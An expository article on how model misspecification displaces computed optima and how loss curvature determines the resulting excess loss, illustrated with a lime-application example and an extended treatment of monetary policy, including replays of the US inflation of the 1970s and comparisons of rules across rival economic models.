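# Model misspecification and sharp loss functions: when the optimal policy of a wrong model performs poorly

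## Wrong models, computed optima and the shape of the loss

Model misspecification is a mismatch between a model and the process that produces the outcomes. It matters most when someone uses the model to optimize. Central banks, engineers, fund managers and fisheries agencies write down a model, assign a loss to each outcome and compute the action with the lowest loss. That action is the best one within the model, but in reality it may be nearly as good as the best available action, or it may do serious damage. The result depends on how far the computed action is from the action that is best in reality, and on how fast losses rise around that best action.

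A farmer treating acid soil has one variable to choose, the amount of lime. Too little hurts the crop, and too much wastes money. Pannell (2006), in *Thinking like an economist 24*, describes a case from the wheatbelt of Western Australia in which profit peaks at 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate between 1.8 and 4.3 tonnes gives a payoff within 5 per cent of the maximum. Pannell concedes that the 2.7 figure is probably wrong, because measurement errors, sampling errors and guesswork all went into the curve. A farmer who trusts it and is half a tonne out loses very little, though in many other problems a similar error does more harm.

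A policy is a rule or plan that assigns an action to each set of circumstances; "spread 2.7 tonnes" is a very simple one. A loss function is a formula that measures how bad an outcome is, so lower is better. Profit with its sign reversed is one example. The computed optimum is the action or policy with the lowest loss according to the model, the true optimum is the one with the lowest loss in the real world, and the displacement is the distance between them. Excess loss, or regret, is the loss incurred minus the loss the true optimum would have given. A scenario is one fully specified possible state of the world for testing a policy, such as, for the farmer, one soil acidity, one wheat price and one season of rain. Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term, means choosing something that meets a stated standard of good enough instead of the best available.

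### Parameter error, structural error and models that go out of date

Recent theoretical work defines misspecification narrowly. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a family of probability distributions, one for each value of its parameters, and calls the family misspecified if it doesn't contain the true distribution. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) uses the same criterion. Under this definition, a model with the right equation and a wrong parameter value is badly estimated, not misspecified.

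That definition is too narrow for someone about to act. People optimize an equation with its numbers filled in, so a wrong number displaces the optimum just as a wrong equation does. Under the wider definition, a model is misspecified whenever its assumptions or parameter values fail to match the process that produces the outcomes. This covers three kinds of fault, and more data affects each differently.

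Parameter error is the mildest way for a model to be wrong. The farmer's yield curve has the right shape, but the estimated response to lime is too high. More field trials of the same kind will bring the estimate closer to the truth.

A model has a structural error when no setting of its parameters would make it correct, for example when yield depends on rainfall and the model leaves rainfall out. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) compares the two kinds of error in a linear regression. In one version, the learner starts from a wrong guess about the average size of the coefficients, and in the other, the model is missing a feature. Data can correct the wrong guess because the true coefficients are still possible under it, whereas a missing feature rules them out from the start.

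As data accumulate, the beliefs of a Bayesian learner with a structurally wrong model concentrate on whichever parameter value fits best, meaning the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another). Esponda and Pouzo give this standard result, which goes back to the statistician Robert Berk in 1966. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner allows only the probabilities 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 for heads. The learner becomes certain of 0.6, so confidence after a long run of data is no evidence that the model is right. If the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, which fit a fair coin equally badly, beliefs never settle and swing forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

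An outdated model was once correct. It may have been estimated from excellent data and may still fit them perfectly. *Misspecification in Econometrics* (Armstrong, 2025) defines misspecification broadly enough to include this case. A model can fail as a description of the data at hand, or it can fail in the assumptions needed to apply its results to a policy or to new observations. The simplest of those assumptions is that the process will continue unchanged. More old data make the problem worse, because they tie the estimate more closely to a process that no longer exists.

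The same break can occur between places. In *You've Got to Be Efficient*, Adusumilli (2026) imagines an official who must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States based on a trial run only in Pennsylvania. Each outcome is either a success or a failure, so there is no functional form to get wrong. But the drug's effect in Pennsylvania may differ from its effect in the country as a whole, and a more flexible model of the Pennsylvania data cannot correct for that difference.

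Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, consider a decision-maker who has several models and fears that none of them is correct. Their criterion judges each option by its worst case over all probability distributions, with a penalty that grows with a distribution's distance from the nearest model, so that far-fetched distributions count for less. They also quote the statistician George Box, who accepted that all models are wrong and wanted scientists to look for the errors that matter: "It is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." Identifying those errors requires measuring how much each one adds to the loss. Near a smooth minimum, a simple formula gives this amount.

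### What a displacement costs

Write L(a) for the true loss from action a, a* for the true optimum and d for the displacement. A Taylor expansion around the optimum gives

L(a* + d) ≈ L(a*) + L′(a*)·d + ½L″(a*)·d².

At a minimum in the interior of the permitted range the slope L′(a*) is zero, or a small step one way or the other would lower the loss. The middle term drops out, and what remains is

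excess loss ≈ ½ × curvature × displacement²,

where the curvature is the second derivative L″(a*), the rate at which the slope itself changes. A minimum with high curvature is sharp, one with low curvature flat.

Suppose the loss is 10(a − θ)², where a is the action and θ is the quantity it should match. The curvature is 20. If the model's value for θ is off by 2, the computed optimum is also off by 2, and the excess loss is ½ × 20 × 2² = 40. With the loss 0.1(a − θ)², the curvature is 0.2 and the same error gives an excess loss of 0.4. The formula is exact here because both losses are quadratic. Excess loss grows with the square of the error, so reducing the error from 2 to 0.2 lowers the excess loss for the sharper function to 0.4 as well.

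Curvature alone means little, because it depends on units. Measuring lime in kilograms instead of tonnes divides the curvature of the farmer's loss by a million and multiplies the squared displacement by a million, so only their product is meaningful. Calling a loss sharp means that errors of the size one expects to make increase it substantially.

The formula also gives the extra loss from an ageing model. If θ drifts by half a unit a year and the policy stays fixed, the displacement after four years is 2, and the sharp loss is running at 40 a year above its minimum. The excess loss averages about 13 a year over the four years, because it is small in the early years. For a steady drift, this average grows with the square of the time between updates, so updating twice as often cuts it to a quarter.

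With several actions at once, every direction of error has its own steepness. Collect the displacements in a list d, and all the second derivatives of the loss in a matrix H, the Hessian. Then

excess loss ≈ ½ dᵀHd.

For a quadratic loss, the excess loss is half the squared size of the error times the curvature of the loss in the direction of the error. Suppose two power stations must together supply 10 units, and the loss is 10(x + y − 10)² + 0.1(x − y)², where x and y are their outputs. The best plan is 5 and 5. If the model sets both stations one unit too high, total supply is off by two and the excess loss is 40. If it sets one station a unit too high and the other a unit too low, the total is still right and the excess loss is only 0.4. Both plans are the same distance from the best one, but the loss is much more sensitive to errors in total supply than to errors in how it is split.

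Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, reach the same expression for decisions based on fitted models. Once misspecification outweighs the noise in the data, the regret, scaled for sample size, tends to ½bᵀVb, where b is the displacement caused by misspecification and V is the matrix of curvatures. They also show that some structural errors hardly displace the decision. Suppose the model is a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the true distribution is such a curve tilted a little towards high values. The true distribution is outside the model family however slight the tilt, but fitting the mean absorbs most of the tilt, and the remaining displacement is negligible compared with the noise.

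Whether a false model is worth using depends on the alternative. Lan and colleagues compare a method that fits a model and then optimizes to a model-free method that chooses whatever action would have done best on past data. The model-free method has lower regret when misspecification is large relative to the noise. When misspecification is small, fitting a model gives lower regret, because even a slightly wrong model makes the estimate less sensitive to noise in the data. Simulations of ordering problems with a few kinds of misspecification showed the same pattern.

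### When a steep loss is the safer one

In general, how far an error in θ moves the action depends on the curvature of the loss as well as the size of the error. The two worked losses seem to show that sharp minima are the dangerous ones, but both examples rest on the assumption that an error of 2 in θ moves the action by 2.

To see how, write the loss as L(a, θ) and let the model have θ wrong by a small amount δ. The computed optimum is the point where the slope in a is zero. Getting θ wrong changes that slope by δ times the cross-derivative, which measures how strongly the slope in a responds to θ. Moving the action by d changes the slope by d times the curvature. For the slope to come back to zero the two changes must cancel, so

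d ≈ −(cross-derivative ÷ curvature) × δ.

This is the implicit function theorem at work, and *Second-Order Sensitivity Analysis for Bilevel Optimization* (2022) proves it in just this way, by differentiating the condition that defines the solution and solving for the derivative. Put the displacement into the excess-loss formula and one power of the curvature cancels:

excess loss ≈ (cross-derivative)² × δ² ÷ (2 × curvature).

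Curvature is now in the denominator, so if the cross-derivative stays fixed, greater curvature reduces the loss caused by the model error. The loss rises faster around the true optimum, but the computed optimum is closer to it, and the second effect is larger because displacement is squared.

Two losses with the same curvature k show the contrast. The first is a tracking loss, ½k(a − θ)², in which the action has to match θ. Its cross-derivative is −k, so it grows in step with the curvature. The displacement is δ whatever k may be, and the error costs ½kδ². The second is ½ka² − θa. One can read it as the problem of a firm that chooses an output a, sells it at a price θ and bears a production cost of ½ka²; the loss is cost minus revenue. Here the cross-derivative is −1 at any curvature. The best output is θ/k, a misjudged price displaces it by δ/k, and the error costs δ²/(2k). For an error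 of 2 in θ:

| Loss | Curvature k | Displacement | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, ½k(a − θ)² | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Tracking, ½k(a − θ)² | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Output, ½ka² − θa | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Output, ½ka² − θa | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

The firm with steeply rising costs barely adjusts its output to the price, so misjudging the price does it little harm, while the firm with a flat cost curve changes its output by 10 units in response to the same mistake. An investor who weighs expected return against variance has the same form of loss as the second firm, with expected return in place of price.

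The tracking loss expands to ½ka² − kθa plus a term that does not involve the action. The difference arises because k also multiplies θ, which is the only change from the firm's problem. In a real problem, one therefore has to ask whether whatever makes the loss steep also makes the right action more sensitive to the quantity in doubt, rather than simply whether the loss is steep.

Underestimating the curvature does more harm than overestimating it by the same factor, because it leads the optimizer to move too far. If the price is 2 and the true k is 1, the firm should produce 2 units, for a profit of 2. If it believes k is 2, it produces 1 unit and earns 1.5. If it believes k is ½, it produces 4 units, its costs equal its revenue, and it earns nothing. Overestimating k by a factor of two therefore costs the firm 0.5, while underestimating it by the same factor costs 2. If the firm's estimate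 is less than half the true value, it would do better to produce nothing.

### Why smooth minima forgive small errors, and when they stop

Small departures from the optimum add little loss because a smooth loss function has zero slope at its minimum. Near the minimum, a departure a tenth as large adds only about a hundredth as much loss. Pannell (2006) argues in *Flat Earth Economics* that in many economic decisions even large departures from the optimum make little difference to the payoff, which leaves managers room to consider things the model left out. A flat loss function also limits the value of better information, because research that removed the error completely could save no more than the excess loss.

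When the loss has a kink at its minimum, even a small error adds a loss proportional to its size. Suppose a seller orders stock before demand is known, and pays 5 for each unit left over and 1 for each unit short, the costs that Lan and colleagues use in their simulations. If demand were certain, the loss would be V-shaped, and ordering 0.1 too much would cost 0.5. If demand instead follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the average loss is a smooth function of the order. At the best order, the expected cost of one more unit left over balances the expected cost of one more unit short, so the slope is zero, and the curvature is about 1.5. Ordering 0.1 too much then adds less than 0.01 to the average loss. Uncertainty about demand smooths out the kink, though it also raises the seller's average loss.

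Practitioners often assume a quadratic loss for convenience. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) recalled a method for scheduling a factory's production and workforce under fluctuating orders. With quadratic costs, the best decision rule is linear and easy to compute, and it requires only the expected value of future sales, which economists call certainty equivalence. Simon acknowledged that the rule is optimal only in the simplified world and is at best satisfactory in the real one that the quadratic function approximates.

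Large errors move the action outside the region where the approximation holds. The lime curve is asymmetric even over its flat stretch. Its 5 per cent band reaches 0.9 tonnes below the peak and 1.6 tonnes above it, so if the payoff is down by the full 5 per cent at both ends, a quadratic fitted to the low side would predict a drop of about 16 per cent at the high end. Applying too little lime reduces the payoff more than applying too much by the same amount, so a farmer unsure of the optimum would do well to err towards applying more. With a symmetric loss, there may be no reason to err in either direction. Adusumilli finds that for estimating a quantity, and for deciding whether to adopt a treatment, the best rule in large samples is the same however misspecified the model is. This result depends on symmetry in both the loss and the set of possible errors, and the loss that remains under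 the best rule may still be large.

The formula also uses the curvature of the true loss, which is unknown. A margin for error calculated from a model therefore depends on the model's curvature being right. Pannell's reassuring band, for example, comes from the same doubtful curve as the 2.7 tonnes. If only the peak is in the wrong place, the damage is slight, but if the real curve is much narrower, the band is no reassurance.

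When constraints put the best permitted action at a limit, such as a budget or the capacity of a pipe, the loss may still be sloping downward there instead of being flat. Stepping back from the limit then raises the loss in proportion to the step, and stepping past it may be impossible or may bring a sudden heavy penalty. The analysis by Lan and colleagues excludes such cases because it requires a smooth expected cost, a unique minimum in the interior and an invertible matrix of second derivatives. The last condition rules out any direction in which the loss is flat to second order, where the displacement formula would divide by zero.

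The formula also fails when a policy makes the system unstable. Some policies act repeatedly on a system that responds to them. If a small error in the model makes such a policy's corrections amplify deviations instead of damping them, the accumulated loss has no upper limit.

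## Monetary policy and the American inflation of the 1970s

A central bank sets its interest rate using uncertain estimates of where the economy stands, where it ought to be and what the interest rate will do to it. In one special case this uncertainty makes no difference to the best setting. Let the loss be (x − θ)², where x is the setting the bank chooses and θ is the right one, which nobody knows exactly. If θ has mean m and variance s², the average loss is

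(x − m)² + s².

The bank's choice affects only the first term, so it should set x = m, as though it knew that θ was equal to m. This is the certainty equivalence that made Simon's factory schedules easy to compute. Uncertainty about θ adds s² to the average loss whatever the bank chooses. The result requires a quadratic loss and a correct mean. If the bank has the mean wrong by b, its average loss rises by b², even if it has judged the spread correctly.

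### Brainard's case for caution

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who is unsure how strongly the policy lever works. Suppose a bank wants to raise spending by 10, and each unit of the lever raises it by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance. The average effect is 1, so a bank acting on the mean sets the lever at 10. Spending then rises by 5 or by 15, and the loss is 25 either way. For any setting x the average loss is

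(x − 10)² + 0.25x².

The second term is the variance that the lever creates, which grows with the square of the setting. The sum is smallest at x = 8, where spending rises by either 4 or 12. The losses are then 36 and 4, which average 20. In general, the best setting is the target times the mean effect, divided by the sum of the mean effect squared and the variance of the effect. Here that is 10 ÷ 1.25 = 8.

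Caution reduces the average loss only slightly in this example. The average loss has a curvature of 2.5, so by the excess-loss formula, choosing 10 instead of 8 adds ½ × 2.5 × 2² = 5 to it, whereas doing nothing would give a loss of 100. Caution helps more when the uncertainty is greater. If the effect per unit were either 0 or 2, acting on the mean would give an average loss of 100, the same as doing nothing, while a setting of 5 would give an average loss of 50.

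Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the American central bank), saw this logic in the Fed's decisions of the 1990s. Unemployment was low enough that many expected inflation to rise. In a Federal Reserve (2024) speech, Jefferson recalled that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, kept persuading colleagues to wait one more meeting before raising interest rates. They raised rates only once while inflation fell from above 2 per cent in 1996 to below 2 per cent in 1997 and 1998.

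Brainard's analysis takes the structure of the model as given and assigns probabilities to its parameters. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, points out that policymakers may be just as unsure which variables and lags belong in the model.

### When uncertainty calls for more force

Uncertainty about how long inflation lasts can reverse Brainard's advice. Suppose inflation is 10 units too high and the bank can remove x of them now, which adds x² to its loss. The remaining inflation adds its square to the loss this year. Next year it is multiplied by a persistence factor, and the square of the result is added too. If the factor is certain to be 1, the total loss is x² + 2(10 − x)² and the best x is 6.7. If the factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is still 1 but its average square is 1.25. The expected loss becomes x² + 2.25(10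 − x)², and the best x rises to 6.9. Removing more inflation now reduces the risk that uncertain persistence creates for next year.

Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found this effect in a dynamic model of the economy, where uncertain persistence can justify a stronger response to shocks, while uncertainty about the other parameters weakens the response. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the idea to Roger Craine in 1979 and lists later studies that confirmed it in more complex models. Jefferson made a related exception to caution, saying that high uncertainty could justify an aggressive response if the public's expectations of inflation were at risk of becoming unanchored, according to investingLive's *Fed's Jefferson doesn't comment on monetary policy or his economic outlook* (2023).

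Robust control gives another reason for a less cautious policy. It chooses the policy whose worst result, over a range of possible models, is least bad. In Brainard's example, a setting of 8 produces a loss of 36 if the lever is weak, while a setting of 10 never produces a loss above 25. A bank that guards against the worst case therefore chooses 10, as does a bank that ignores the uncertainty. Del Negro and Schorfheide (2005), in *Monetary Policy Analysis with Potentially Misspecified Models*, object that a policy chosen this way may do poorly on average, and that someone still has to decide how bad a case to consider.

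All these calculations assume that the bank's central estimate is right, or at least that its range of possibilities includes the truth. In the United States in the late 1960s, the central estimate was badly wrong and stayed wrong for years.

### The misjudged natural rate of unemployment

The natural rate of unemployment is the rate at which inflation tends neither to rise nor to fall. Economists cannot observe it, so they infer it from prices and employment. In 1962 the President's Council of Economic Advisers took 4 per cent unemployment as a prudent target for full employment, and many economists thought this target unambitious. Later estimates put the natural rate at roughly 6 per cent by the end of the 1960s.

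Orphanides and Williams (2013), in *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations*, describe how much depended on the choice of unemployment target. In December 1965, with unemployment a little above 4 per cent, the Fed's Board voted four to three to raise the rate at which it lends to banks from 4 to 4.5 per cent. The dissenters thought the economy still had room to grow, and one of them, Sherman Maisel, suggested to Congress that the right unemployment target might now be 3 per cent. The chairman, William McChesney Martin, who doubted that anyone could measure the economy so precisely, told the same hearing that the Board had never settled on a target of 3, 4 or 5 per cent.

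In August 1970, unemployment stood at 5 per cent. The Fed's staff took this as a sign of substantial slack, and told the Board that a recovery over the coming year carried virtually no risk of adding to inflation. Inflation had already climbed from below 2 per cent in the early 1960s to over 5 per cent, and in 1975 it peaked at about 10 per cent. From the mid-1960s through the 1970s, estimates of the natural rate of unemployment made at the time differed from later estimates by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

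The Fed did not set interest rates by formal optimization at the time. Its staff completed their first ambitious attempt in the mid-1970s, but policymakers never adopted it. To examine whether better optimization would have prevented the inflation, Orphanides and Williams therefore computed what a modern optimal policy would have done under the same conditions.

### Replaying 1966 to 2003

Their model has two equations, with time measured in quarters:

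u = 0.5uᵉ + 0.5u₋₁ + 0.056(i − πᵉ − r*) + shock

π = 0.5πᵉ + 0.5π₋₁ − 0.294(u − u*) + shock

Here u is unemployment, π inflation, i the short-term interest rate, r* the natural real interest rate and u* the natural rate of unemployment. The superscript e marks the public's expectation, and the subscript −1 marks last quarter's value. A higher real interest rate raises unemployment. Each point of unemployment below the natural rate directly adds about 0.3 points to annual inflation, and the effect persists because inflation depends on its own past and on what people expect. Orphanides and Williams estimated the equations on data from 1968 to 2004, using professional forecasts as the measure of expectations.

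The loss to minimize is

L = Var(π − 2) + λVar(u − u*) + Var(Δi).

The loss function penalizes inflation away from 2 per cent, unemployment away from its natural rate, and abrupt changes in the interest rate. The weight on unemployment is λ. A value of 4 gives equal weight to inflation and output, because output varies about twice as much around its potential as unemployment does around the natural rate. A value of 16 represents the priorities of the 1960s and 1970s.

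The computed optimum assumes that the bank knows the natural rate and that the public has rational expectations, meaning that its forecasts match the model's own. In the simulations, the public instead forecasts with a statistical model that it re-estimates every quarter, giving recent data more weight. The bank uses either the true natural rate, the estimates people had at the time, or estimates from a Kalman filter, a statistical method that revises its estimate of the natural rate when inflation differs from its forecast.

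Orphanides and Williams used the model to work out which shocks would exactly reproduce the historical record. They then kept the shocks, replaced the policy and ran the model again from 1966 to 2003. They used later estimates from the Congressional Budget Office as the true natural rate. They also started each run with the public holding expectations suited to the policy in force, which favours every policy tested.

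These are the losses for 1966 to 1979, all with a weight of 16 on unemployment:

| Policy | Natural rate known | Kalman filter estimates | Historical misjudgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for weight 16 | 11.4 | 31.2 | 43.4 |
| Optimized for weight 4 | 13.0 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| Optimized for weight 0 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| Simple robust rule | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |

The actual historical outcome has a loss of 56.5. When the central bank knows the natural rate, the policy optimized for the stated loss does best, and a policy computed as if unemployment did not matter has a loss 6.5 higher. When the bank misjudges the natural rate as it did historically, the policy that ignores unemployment produces less than half the loss of the optimized policy, a reduction of 23.1, even though the loss counts unemployment heavily.

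The pattern is the same over the whole period to 2003, though the numbers are smaller. The misjudgments raise the loss from 7.3 to 22.5 for the policy optimized for weight 16, and from 10.0 to 12.9 for the one optimized for weight 0. The pattern also holds when the losses are scored with a lighter weight. With a weight of 4 over 1966 to 1979, the misjudgments raise the loss from 5.6 to 14.9 for the policy optimized for that weight, while the simple rule has a loss of 7.6.

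The Kalman filter is a reasonable way to form the best estimate that certainty equivalence requires. But its estimate of the natural rate starts at 4 per cent and moves slowly, because most surprises in inflation are noise. A faster filter would have done better in this episode.

### Why the heavier weight did the damage

Orphanides and Williams write each optimal policy as a formula that sets the interest rate based on the previous three quarters of inflation, unemployment and interest rates. Under the policy for weight 16, each point of unemployment above the estimated natural rate last quarter lowers the interest rate by 3.70 points. The terms for the two quarters before that offset most of the cut, so if the gap lasts, the net cut is 1.04 points every quarter, compared with 0.69 points for weight 4 and 0.48 for weight 0. The response to lasting inflation is nearly the same under all three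 policies, which raise the interest rate by between 0.21 and 0.25 points a quarter for each point of inflation above target.

Now suppose the bank goes on believing that the natural rate is one point lower than it is. In this model unemployment eventually returns to its true natural rate whatever the bank believes, so the bank perceives a point of slack that never goes away. It keeps pushing the interest rate down until inflation is high enough to offset the push. If inflation settles p points above target, the interest rate must also settle p points above normal, because otherwise the real interest rate would be wrong. The policy for weight 16 carries over 0.90 of past interest rates, so

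p = 0.90p + 0.21p − 1.04,

which gives p of about 9. The same calculation gives about 5 points of extra inflation for weight 4 and 3 for weight 0. The simulated 1970s ended before any policy had gone that far, but inflation strayed from target in the same order, by a typical 4.7, 3.2 and 2.3 points.

The unemployment term λ(u − u*)² is a tracking loss, so giving it more weight does not shrink the displacement. The policy with λ = 0 still responds to unemployment, because unemployment helps to predict inflation, but it responds less, so the same misjudgment displaces it less. Even under this policy, inflation reached 6 per cent in the mid-1970s before the policy brought it down.

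The heavy weight did not make unemployment steadier either. Under the historical misjudgments, unemployment typically strayed 1.1 points from its natural rate with the weight-16 policy, 1.0 with the weight-0 policy and 0.9 with the simple rule. Years of low interest rates had led the public to expect inflation, so expectations were no longer tied to the 2 per cent target when the oil and food shocks of the 1970s hit.

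The simple rule avoids the natural rate altogether:

i = i₋₁ + 1.74(forecast inflation − target) − 1.19(u₋₁ − u₋₂).

This rule responds to whether unemployment is rising or falling, not to its distance from an estimated natural rate, so its score is the same in all three columns. When the natural rate is known, however, ignoring it makes the score worse, at 17.4 rather than 11.4.

### A public that learns

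The earlier *Learning, Expectations Formation, and the Pitfalls of Optimal Control Monetary Policy* (Orphanides and Williams, 2008) assumes that the central bank knows the natural rate, which is constant, and has the right equations for unemployment and inflation. The bank is wrong only about how people form expectations.

The error is modest. In the main experiment, the public uses a forecasting model of the correct form but keeps re-estimating it, with an effective memory of about 25 years of data. Over 10,000 simulated years, with a weight of 4 on unemployment, the loss under the optimal policy is 13.39, compared with 6.65 when expectations are rational. The loss is 8.63 with a memory of about 50 years and 17.45 with a memory of 16 years.

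The optimal policy depends heavily on the public understanding it. After a shock that adds 1.3 points to inflation, it raises the interest rate by only about 0.3 points. Under rational expectations this is enough, because people foresee the bank's future policy and the later period of below-target inflation it will produce. But people who infer the bank's behaviour from recent data see inflation staying high and come to expect more of it.

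Two simple rules do better than the optimal policy when the public learns. One reacts to forecast inflation and the level of unemployment, and its loss rises from 6.97 under rational expectations to 9.78 under learning. The loss from the other, which Orphanides and Williams later tested on the 1970s, rises from 7.43 to 10.66. The first rule's loss is therefore 0.32 higher than the optimal policy's when the bank is right to assume rational expectations, and 3.61 lower when the public learns instead. Both rules respond more strongly to inflation than the optimal policy does, which keeps expectations near the target.

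A central bank can also keep optimizing but change the loss function it minimizes. Orphanides and Williams searched for the weights that would minimize society's loss under learning. The best weights were 1.2 on unemployment, down from 4, and 0.2 on interest-rate changes, down from 1. With these weights, society's loss was 10.23, about the same as with the simple rules. Optimizing with the altered weights worked better here than optimizing with society's own, because the altered weights compensated for the false assumption about expectations.

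### How much error rival models tolerate

Both studies examine what happens when one assumption in one model fails. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, instead used three models that describe the whole economy differently. Spending and inflation depend on people's expectations in the forward-looking model, but only on the past in the backward-looking model, which Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson built. The third model is a hybrid. Levin and Williams computed the optimal policy for each model and ran it in the other two.

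The table shows the percentage by which the loss exceeds the lowest attainable in each model. The loss puts equal weight on inflation and output, and half as much on interest-rate changes. The last row shows a single rule whose three coefficients were chosen to minimize the average loss across the models.

| Policy | In the forward-looking model | In the hybrid model | In the backward-looking model |
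|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the forward-looking model | 0 | 84 | unstable |
| Optimal for the hybrid model | 144 | 0 | 68 |
| Optimal for the backward-looking model | 49 | 32 | 0 |
| Compromise rule | 26 | 15 | 12 |

For comparison, Levin and Williams calculate that the actual loss in the 1970s was about 125 per cent higher than in the 1990s. They consider an excess of 25 or even 50 per cent satisfactory and anything much above 100 per cent unacceptable.

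The unstable entry arises because the best simple rule for the forward-looking model puts a coefficient of 1.5 on last quarter's interest rate, so any rise leads to a larger one unless inflation or output falls. In the forward-looking model, people expect this escalation and cut their spending at once, so rates don't have to escalate. In the backward-looking model, expected future policy has no effect, so the interest rate escalates, the economy reacts late, and the swings grow without limit.

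Levin and Williams explain the successes and failures by what they call fault tolerance. They move one coefficient of a policy away from its optimal value, hold the others fixed and measure how fast the loss rises. A fault-tolerant model has a flat minimum, so the loss rises slowly. When the models' flat regions overlap, a single rule can do well in all of them, even if their optimal rules are far apart. If one model has a sharp minimum, the rule has to be close to that model's optimum, which adds little to the loss in the other models as long as their minima are flat. If two models have sharp minima in different places, no rule will do well in both.

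The compromise succeeds only if the bank cares about output as well as inflation. With no weight on output, its loss exceeds the lowest attainable loss by 127, 61 and 38 per cent in the three models, because they require different responses to output. In the forward-looking and hybrid models, a bank that cares only about inflation should ignore output almost entirely. In the backward-looking model, the same bank must respond to output strongly, because interest rates affect inflation only through output. In each case, losses rise steeply as policy moves away from the optimal response.

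The apparent conflict with the replay of the 1970s, in which the policy for weight 0 was the safest of the optimal ones, comes from two differences between the exercises. Orphanides and Williams used the zero weight only to compute a policy and counted unemployment when judging the result, whereas Levin and Williams treat the zero weight as the bank's actual goal. Levin and Williams also assume that the bank measures potential output correctly, which removes the error that caused the damage in the 1970s. A rule that performs well across competing models of the economy may still perform poorly when the natural rate is mismeasured.

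More detailed policies tend to perform worse outside the model they were designed for. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty*, found that rules with extra coefficients could fit one model's dynamics closely but typically did poorly in the others. A rule that sets the interest rate by adjusting last quarter's rate did well in all four of their models. But all four assumed rational expectations, and rules of this type usually produce instability in Rudebusch and Svensson's backward-looking model.

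### The defence of optimal control

Svensson has argued for optimal policies in the form of targeting rules, which state a relation between inflation and output that the bank should bring about. According to Levin and Williams, defenders of such rules argue that they stay optimal when the pattern of shocks changes, and regard this as the main sense in which a policy should be robust. This is an advantage over a formula tuned to one pattern of shocks, but a targeting rule still depends on the model's account of how inflation and output respond to each other. The three optimal policies in the table are targeting rules, and they fail where that account is wrong.

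Chow (1977), in *Usefulness of Imperfect Models for the Formulation of Stabilization Policies*, makes a different argument: a model can be badly wrong and still give good advice. Suppose a bank wants to keep y at zero, and

y = a·y₋₁ + c·x + noise,

where x is the policy. The best policy is x = −(a/c)·y₋₁, which depends only on the ratio of the two coefficients. If the true values are 0.9 and 1 and the model has 0.09 and 0.1, both are wrong by a factor of ten and the displacement is zero.

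Chow then tried two larger models, built from published results of the Michigan and Wharton models of the American economy. They gave very different estimates of the effects of government spending and bank reserves. Chow measured losses over twelve quarters and compared each model's policy with a passive one that let both instruments grow at constant rates. If the Michigan-type model was true, its own policy produced a loss of 731, the Wharton-type policy 1,257 and the passive policy 5,446, so the wrong model's policy was still far better than the passive one. If the Wharton-type model was true, its own policy produced a loss of 1,624, the passive policy 9,527 and the Michigan-type policy 27,739, nearly three times the loss from the passive policy.

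Chow recommended the Wharton-type policy, which beat a passive policy whichever of the two models was true, though he warned that it might do badly if neither was close to the truth. Both models fitted the historical data fairly well, so a government could not have used fit to tell which policy was dangerous, but running each policy in the other model revealed it.

Del Negro and Schorfheide's results are more encouraging. They used data to estimate how far the restrictions of a standard model of the economy were off, and found that much of the model's policy advice still held when they allowed for these errors. The central bank should avoid strong reactions to output, react firmly to inflation and change interest rates gradually. In some cases another rule did better, but only slightly. The advice on output agrees with the lesson of the 1970s replay, although it came from a different model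 and method.

The simple rule's success in the 1970s owes something to hindsight. Orphanides and Williams proposed it in 2007, long after economists had come to see the natural rate as a source of the trouble, and they tested it in a model estimated largely on data from the years they were replaying, which nobody had in 1966. The optimal policies had the same benefit, however, since they use the same equations. Orphanides and Williams also chose the rule's two coefficients on the assumption of constant natural rates and rational expectations, so they did not tune the rule to the period's errors.

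The decision to leave the natural rate out of the rule relied on hindsight. A designer in 1966 might have guarded against some other error and kept it in. The rule also carries over last quarter's interest rate in full, the feature that tends to cause instability in the backward-looking model. Orphanides and Williams acknowledge that nobody can prove a policy robust, because it may fail in a model that no one has yet considered.

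### Scenarios at central banks in 2025 and 2026

Central banks have begun to say more in public about how their main forecasts could be wrong. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, reviewed forecasting at the Bank of England and recommended that it publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast. The Bank's Monetary Policy Report of May 2025 included one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent growth in wages and prices. In its strategy statement of June 2025, the European Central Bank committed to considering scenarios and sensitivity analyses along with the most likely path, and its staff projections that month included a mild and a severe scenario for tariffs. The Fed's staff have long prepared alternative simulations for policy meetings, which the Fed publishes about five years later.

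To choose an interest rate using scenarios, a central bank has to run each policy it is considering through every scenario, as Levin and Williams did with their models, and decide whether to judge the policy by its average result or its worst. Which standard it uses matters most when the scenarios differ in how long inflation lasts.

The Fed faced that question in May 2026, when its interest rate was between 3.50 and 3.75 per cent. According to investingLive's *Fed's Jefferson says monetary policy is well positioned to respond* (2026), Jefferson saw more risk of inflation rising than falling, but expected the pressure from tariffs and energy prices to fade. If such pressure will probably fade but might not, Söderström's result is a reason to respond more firmly than the central forecast alone would justify.

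## Feedback controllers and linear programs that fail outright

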